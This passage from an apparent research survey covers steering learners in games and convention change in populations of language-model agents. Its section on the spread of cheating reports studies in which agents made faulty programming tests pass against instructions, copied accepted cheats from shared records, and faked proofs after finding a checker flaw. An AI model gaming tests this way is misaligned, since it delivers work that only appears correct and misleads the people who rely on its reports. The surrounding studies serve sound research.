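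In matching pennies, for example, the optimiser earns 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so the value is 0. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. If the optimiser plays heads when the learner is at even odds, the learner plays tails with probability 0.55 in the next round. The optimiser then plays tails, which earns it about 0.1 on average and returns the learner to even odds. Repeating these two rounds earns the optimiser about 498 over 10,000 rounds. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved bounds that imply no plan can earn more than 500.

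### Reward versus arrival

The hardness results cover two-player games in which the learner follows a known, deterministic rule. The hard games are specially built, and their number of actions grows as a power of T. The constant c in the 2026 proof is 1/(24r), which is at most 1/48, so the loss per round may be small. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the games stay hard after small random changes to the payoffs.

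The optimiser's goal also matters, because maximising reward is a different problem from bringing the learner to a chosen strategy. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, study a family of rules that includes the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. They prove that an optimiser can steer one learner between any two strategies that use all its actions if and only if two conditions hold:

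- Some mixed strategy that uses all the optimiser's actions makes the learner indifferent among all of its own.
- By varying its play, the optimiser can shift the differences between the learner's payoffs in every direction.

Both conditions are easy to check. In the two-agent game, the learner is indifferent between caution and speed when the optimiser is cautious with probability 0.75. A higher probability pushes the learner towards caution and a lower one towards speed, so the optimiser can bring the learner's probability of caution to any value strictly between 0 and 1. The first condition would fail if one of the learner's actions were always strictly better than the other.

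For several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give only sufficient conditions. A single optimiser can't move the ten agents away from all-fast, because its caution raises each other agent's payoff from caution to only 0.2, well below 0.75. Reward guarantees also weaken. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than the Stackelberg value.

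An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to reach the Stackelberg value. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the optimiser uses, in one of the two games some no-regret learner keeps it below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The optimiser can avoid this if it knows enough about the learner's update rule to work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour. Even then, learning may be slow, because in some games finding the best commitment against a mean-based learner takes exponentially many rounds (*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, 2023).

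### Trained steering policies

Several groups have trained agents to steer other learners. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on repeated two-player games. One model updated after every 20 rounds. The other, called the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds and learned from its total reward over those rounds, so it could benefit from changing what its opponent learned. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Shapers led their opponents into outcomes the shapers could exploit in that game and two other competitive ones, and towards cooperation in a stag hunt. The models had only about two billion parameters, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well current models could do this.

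*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) used a related method in a climate simulation with five companies and three investors. When past play has gone well for an agent, the method encourages it to take actions that also benefit the others. Agents trained this way ended with more total wealth than those trained by standard methods, and spent less on reducing climate risk. The researchers first had to make this spending 70 times as effective, because individual and collective interests hardly conflicted under the original settings.

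*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* again uses a mediator that makes payments, but trains the payment policy by reinforcement learning. The training uses simulations of several possible update rules, and the mediator then has a single 500-step run with the real agents. In one test, two agents played a stag hunt and learned at one of two average speeds. The table shows how often each policy brought them within 0.01 of the target and how much it paid.

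| Policy trained for | Success with slower learners | Cost | Success with faster learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Both, inferring the speed | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

In a grid-world version, the agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the mediator saw only their recent behaviour. The agents settled for hares without payments but hunted the stag when paid.

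The largest test had ten agents, and the mediator benefited only if all of them chose action A. Each agent had one of three types, which gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and some agents learned more slowly when payments were high. The mediator identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps using a trained exploration policy, compared with more than 300 using random exploration. After the trained exploration, it came about as close to the target, at about the same cost, as a mediator that knew the types from the start. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) also uses random exploration to gather data, then fits a model of the agents and plans with it.

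These results have no worst-case guarantees. The paper proves that a successful payment policy exists under certain conditions, but not that training will find it, and it assumes that the agents' true update rule is among the simulated ones. The ten-agent test also lacks the main difficulty of moving from all-fast to all-cautious. Its agents' only payoffs were the mediator's payments, so none lost anything by choosing A before the others did.

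## Populations of language-model agents that change conventions

Researchers can write down and analyse the update rules that the learners in the last two sections follow, but nobody can do this for a language model. To find out whether a population of language-model agents would leave one convention for another, researchers have to build the population and try to make it switch.

### The naming game

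*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) mostly uses populations of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two agents drawn at random each choose a name, usually a single letter, from a short list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt gives it the goal of maximising its own points and lists its last five interactions. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents earn points only by matching their current partner.

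With ten names to choose from, populations of all four models settled on a single name, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents did so about as fast.

Some names became the convention much more often than others. When agents could choose only between Q and M, an agent with an empty memory chose each about equally often. But M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the last split could be due to chance.

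The bias comes from how agents react to their history, so testing single agents on their first move would not reveal it. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeat a name that has just matched and switch after a first mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent that tried M and then Q returns to M 85% of the time, while one that tried Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time.

### Overturning a name

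Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in which every agent remembered only one name, and made some agents always use the other name. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
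| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

Each number comes from three to ten runs. For every model except Llama 3, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, so smaller groups might succeed given more time. All four models are old, and they differ so much that the table is a poor guide to current models.

Under the payoffs stated in the prompt, both conventions are Nash equilibria for players that want to maximize their points. An agent that switched alone would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100, and it would prefer the other name only if more than half of its possible partners used it. In a population of 24, 12 committed agents would be needed for that.

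Smaller groups can still succeed against agents that care about points, because each agent sees only its last few partners. Suppose every agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. Occasionally, an agent will meet several committed agents close together and switch, which makes others more likely to switch. In a large population, a committed group of about 17% is enough to convert everyone, or about 11% if agents remember three partners, as the Llama 3 agents did. Claude's 5 of 24 (21%) and Llama 3's 6 of 48 (12.5%) are slightly above these figures.

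The differences between the two directions are harder to explain by the pursuit of points. Matches on Q and M earn the same points, so players that simply maximised points would be equally hard to move from either. Yet Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, even though everyone using Q is an equilibrium of the game in the prompt. After two matches on Q, an agent strays from it about 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% after two matches on M. As in the models of random errors, such a difference in error rates can decide which convention survives.

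The committed agents stayed throughout these experiments. In a separate test with no committed agents, where every agent remembered only one name, all the populations kept their convention except Llama 3.1 on Q. This suggests that if ten committed agents moved a Llama 3.1 population from M to another name it also disfavoured, the population might well go back once they left.

### Objections and extensions

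In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may just be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes further matches on that name more likely.

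In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported that every model they asked took the game to have two players. If agents had kept the first name that matched, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the population would never have agreed. A memorised rule of keeping a successful convention also would not explain why small groups can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 abandons Q.

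Where the agents learned that matching is rewarded matters little to whether they can move between equilibria. It matters more to whether the results apply elsewhere, because agents may behave differently in a situation that doesn't resemble a textbook game.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the experiments to more models and to 11 pairs of words. The two teams share members, so this is not an independent replication. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, which let them simulate very large populations without running the model at every step.

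They found that interaction can strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Above some size, populations that reach agreement always choose the same word. That size ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a small population may not predict what a large one will do.

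Flint and colleagues also calculated whether a very large population would return to each convention after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and words, either both conventions are stable or only the favoured one is. Because the payoffs are symmetric, the disfavoured convention is always a Nash equilibrium, even when it is unstable.

### Opinions without payoffs

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, left payoffs out altogether. They gave an agent a list of the opinions of everyone else in its population, usually 49 others, and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The probability that an agent chose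 the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(m + h))),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h is its own leaning.

An agent following the logit rule would behave the same way if the first opinion's payoff were m + h higher than the second's. We therefore can't tell from the curve whether an agent gains anything by agreeing or only copies. Without payoffs there is no Nash equilibrium to test for, but we can still ask whether a state is stable.

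If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a population can nearly agree for a long time on the opinion its members lean against. De Marzo and colleagues found that this was possible for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. They call such states misaligned, which here means only that the population would have chosen the other opinion if it had started evenly split.

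They then added stubborn agents that never change their opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, their formula implies that six stubborn agents can move fifty ordinary agents to the opinion the ordinary agents lean towards, but that it takes fifteen to move them the other way. The tipping points they observed were close to the predictions across models and opinions.

The experiments also tested whether populations return to their original view after stubborn agents leave. In one, 35 stubborn agents changed the view of 50 Gemma agents on a question about sex and gender, and the new view persisted after the stubborn agents left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

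The researchers also gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents and found that opinion depended on whether the number was rising or falling. This evidence is weaker because some of the difference may only reflect a delay in agents' reactions. The researchers allowed 50 update steps after each change, and if a step means one agent's update, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent had only about one chance to react.

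### The spread of cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a convention that matters more in practice, namely whether agents cheat on programming tests. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to write special code to pass the test and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

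When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

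Comparing 94% with 7% overstates the effect of the example, because the lone agents had not read the sentence about acceptance. In a cleaner experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With an honest record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. Two other models reacted in the same way: the rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

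Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. The table combines results from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20–21% |
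| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw them cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest solution passes. Identical code also spread much further when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid's results therefore support both explanations, that agents learn from the record how to cheat and that they take it as permission.

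The habit of cheating persisted more when the conversation continued than when only notes were passed on. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

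Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Only the first cheater was planted, so later exposure to cheating was not random, and the 44% and 2% figures measure the effect of an example less cleanly than the planted records do. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

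Honesty and cheating are probably not two equilibria of one game here. Acceptance depends only on an agent's own code, so an agent that cared only about acceptance would do best to cheat whatever its teammates did. An agent that cared only about the rule would do best never to cheat. There would be two equilibria only if cheating became more attractive as more agents did it, for example because punishment became less likely, and the experiments specify no such payoff. A simpler explanation is that agents learn from the record how to cheat and what they can get away with. One example can be enough for this, whereas each of the ten agents does better by being cautious only if at least seven others are cautious.

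Other studies have found similar spread. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat and found that these models could induce stronger closed models to cheat too. Vaid notes that in these tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is not enough to conclude that a particular developer's models are immune. The technology site tbreak reports a Google DeepMind study in which one of 100 agents found a flaw in a proof checker. Within 27 minutes, all the remaining problems had fake proofs, while other agents audited the proofs and complained.

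### Training a team to keep one convention

A designer might try to train agents so that only one convention is possible, instead of pushing them out of an existing one. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that teams of language models often perform badly because they switch between incompatible ways of working, such as dividing up a task and debating it. They model a team as a game in which each agent has a private history and sees a shared public record, and their solution rewards agents for randomising.

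In what they call a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, agent i chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(Qᵢ(a) / α),

where Qᵢ(a) is the action's expected long-run reward given how everyone else behaves. The temperature α controls how much the agent randomises, and it can differ between agents and situations. This resembles the logit rule with α = 1/β, except that the probabilities of all the agents must be consistent with one another. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, since agents sometimes choose actions that earn less. Xie and colleagues prove that there is only one such equilibrium if the lowest temperature exceeds a number that measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's incentives.

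In their simplest example, two players earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. The game has three of these equilibria at low temperatures but only one when the temperature is above about 0.26, and in that one both players usually choose L.

However, the surviving equilibrium may not be a good one. If the ten agents randomised in this way, the equilibrium near all-cautious would disappear at temperatures above about 0.073, leaving only one in which almost everyone is fast. Unlike a reference policy in self-play, the temperature doesn't let a designer specify which convention should survive.

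Xie and colleagues built two versions of their method. Both normally use a coordinator and three other agents. The first leaves the language models unchanged and learns which settings to run them with, such as how randomly they generate text, while the second fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the paper reports average gains over comparable methods of 4.3 percentage points for the first version and 8.5 for the second. The paper covers eleven benchmarks in all, including cooperative games.

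The gain from coordination itself seems smaller. With one attempt per problem, the first version averaged 79.8%, compared with 78.5% for three agents with fixed settings. With eight attempts and a selection step, the figures were 81.2% and 79.4%.

It is also unclear whether the trained teams had only one equilibrium. The researchers checked the condition directly only in a text version of the card game Hanabi, because estimating it for the large benchmarks would have taken too much computation. In Hanabi, the condition held after about 20 rounds of training, and teams trained without the reward for randomising kept switching between conventions, while those trained with the researchers' method settled. The fine-tuning runs used temperatures of 0.01 to 0.1, well below the 0.26 required in the simple example, although the threshold differs from game to game.

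### Telling an equilibrium from imitation

A population may keep a convention because each agent would lose by leaving it, or because each agent copies the others. Three measurements would help tell these explanations apart: what an agent would gain by deviating, how large a push it takes to move the population in each direction, and what happens when the push ends.

| Study | Gain from deviating | Push needed in each direction | Behaviour after the push ends |
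|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Known from the prompt | Measured | Tested indirectly |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Undefined | Measured | Measured |
| Vaid | Unknown | Measured only towards cheating | Tested on new problems |
| Xie and colleagues | Estimated during training | Not measured | Not measured |

Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring incentives in a realistic task. They estimate how much more reward an agent would have received from its best action than from the one it took, and stop training when the average falls below 0.1. The estimate comes from a trained network, so it is reliable only if that network has learned the rewards accurately.

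A more direct test is to change the payoffs. Suppose a match on M in the naming game paid 200 points instead of 100. A player maximizing its expected points would then choose M when more than 37.5% of its partners did, rather than more than 50%. This would make it easier for players to leave Q and harder for them to leave M. Neither threshold would change if the agents only copied the majority. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs but have not yet done so.

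The same test would work for the ten agents, whose payoffs already differ. An outsider could hold some of them to one protocol and watch the rest. Agents that follow their payoffs would leave all-fast when the outsider held seven to caution, and all-cautious when it held three to speed. Agents that copy the majority would need five in both cases. Once the rest had switched to caution, the outsider could release the agents it held. If the population then drifted back to speed, all-cautious would not be stable for these agents, even though it is an equilibrium of their game.
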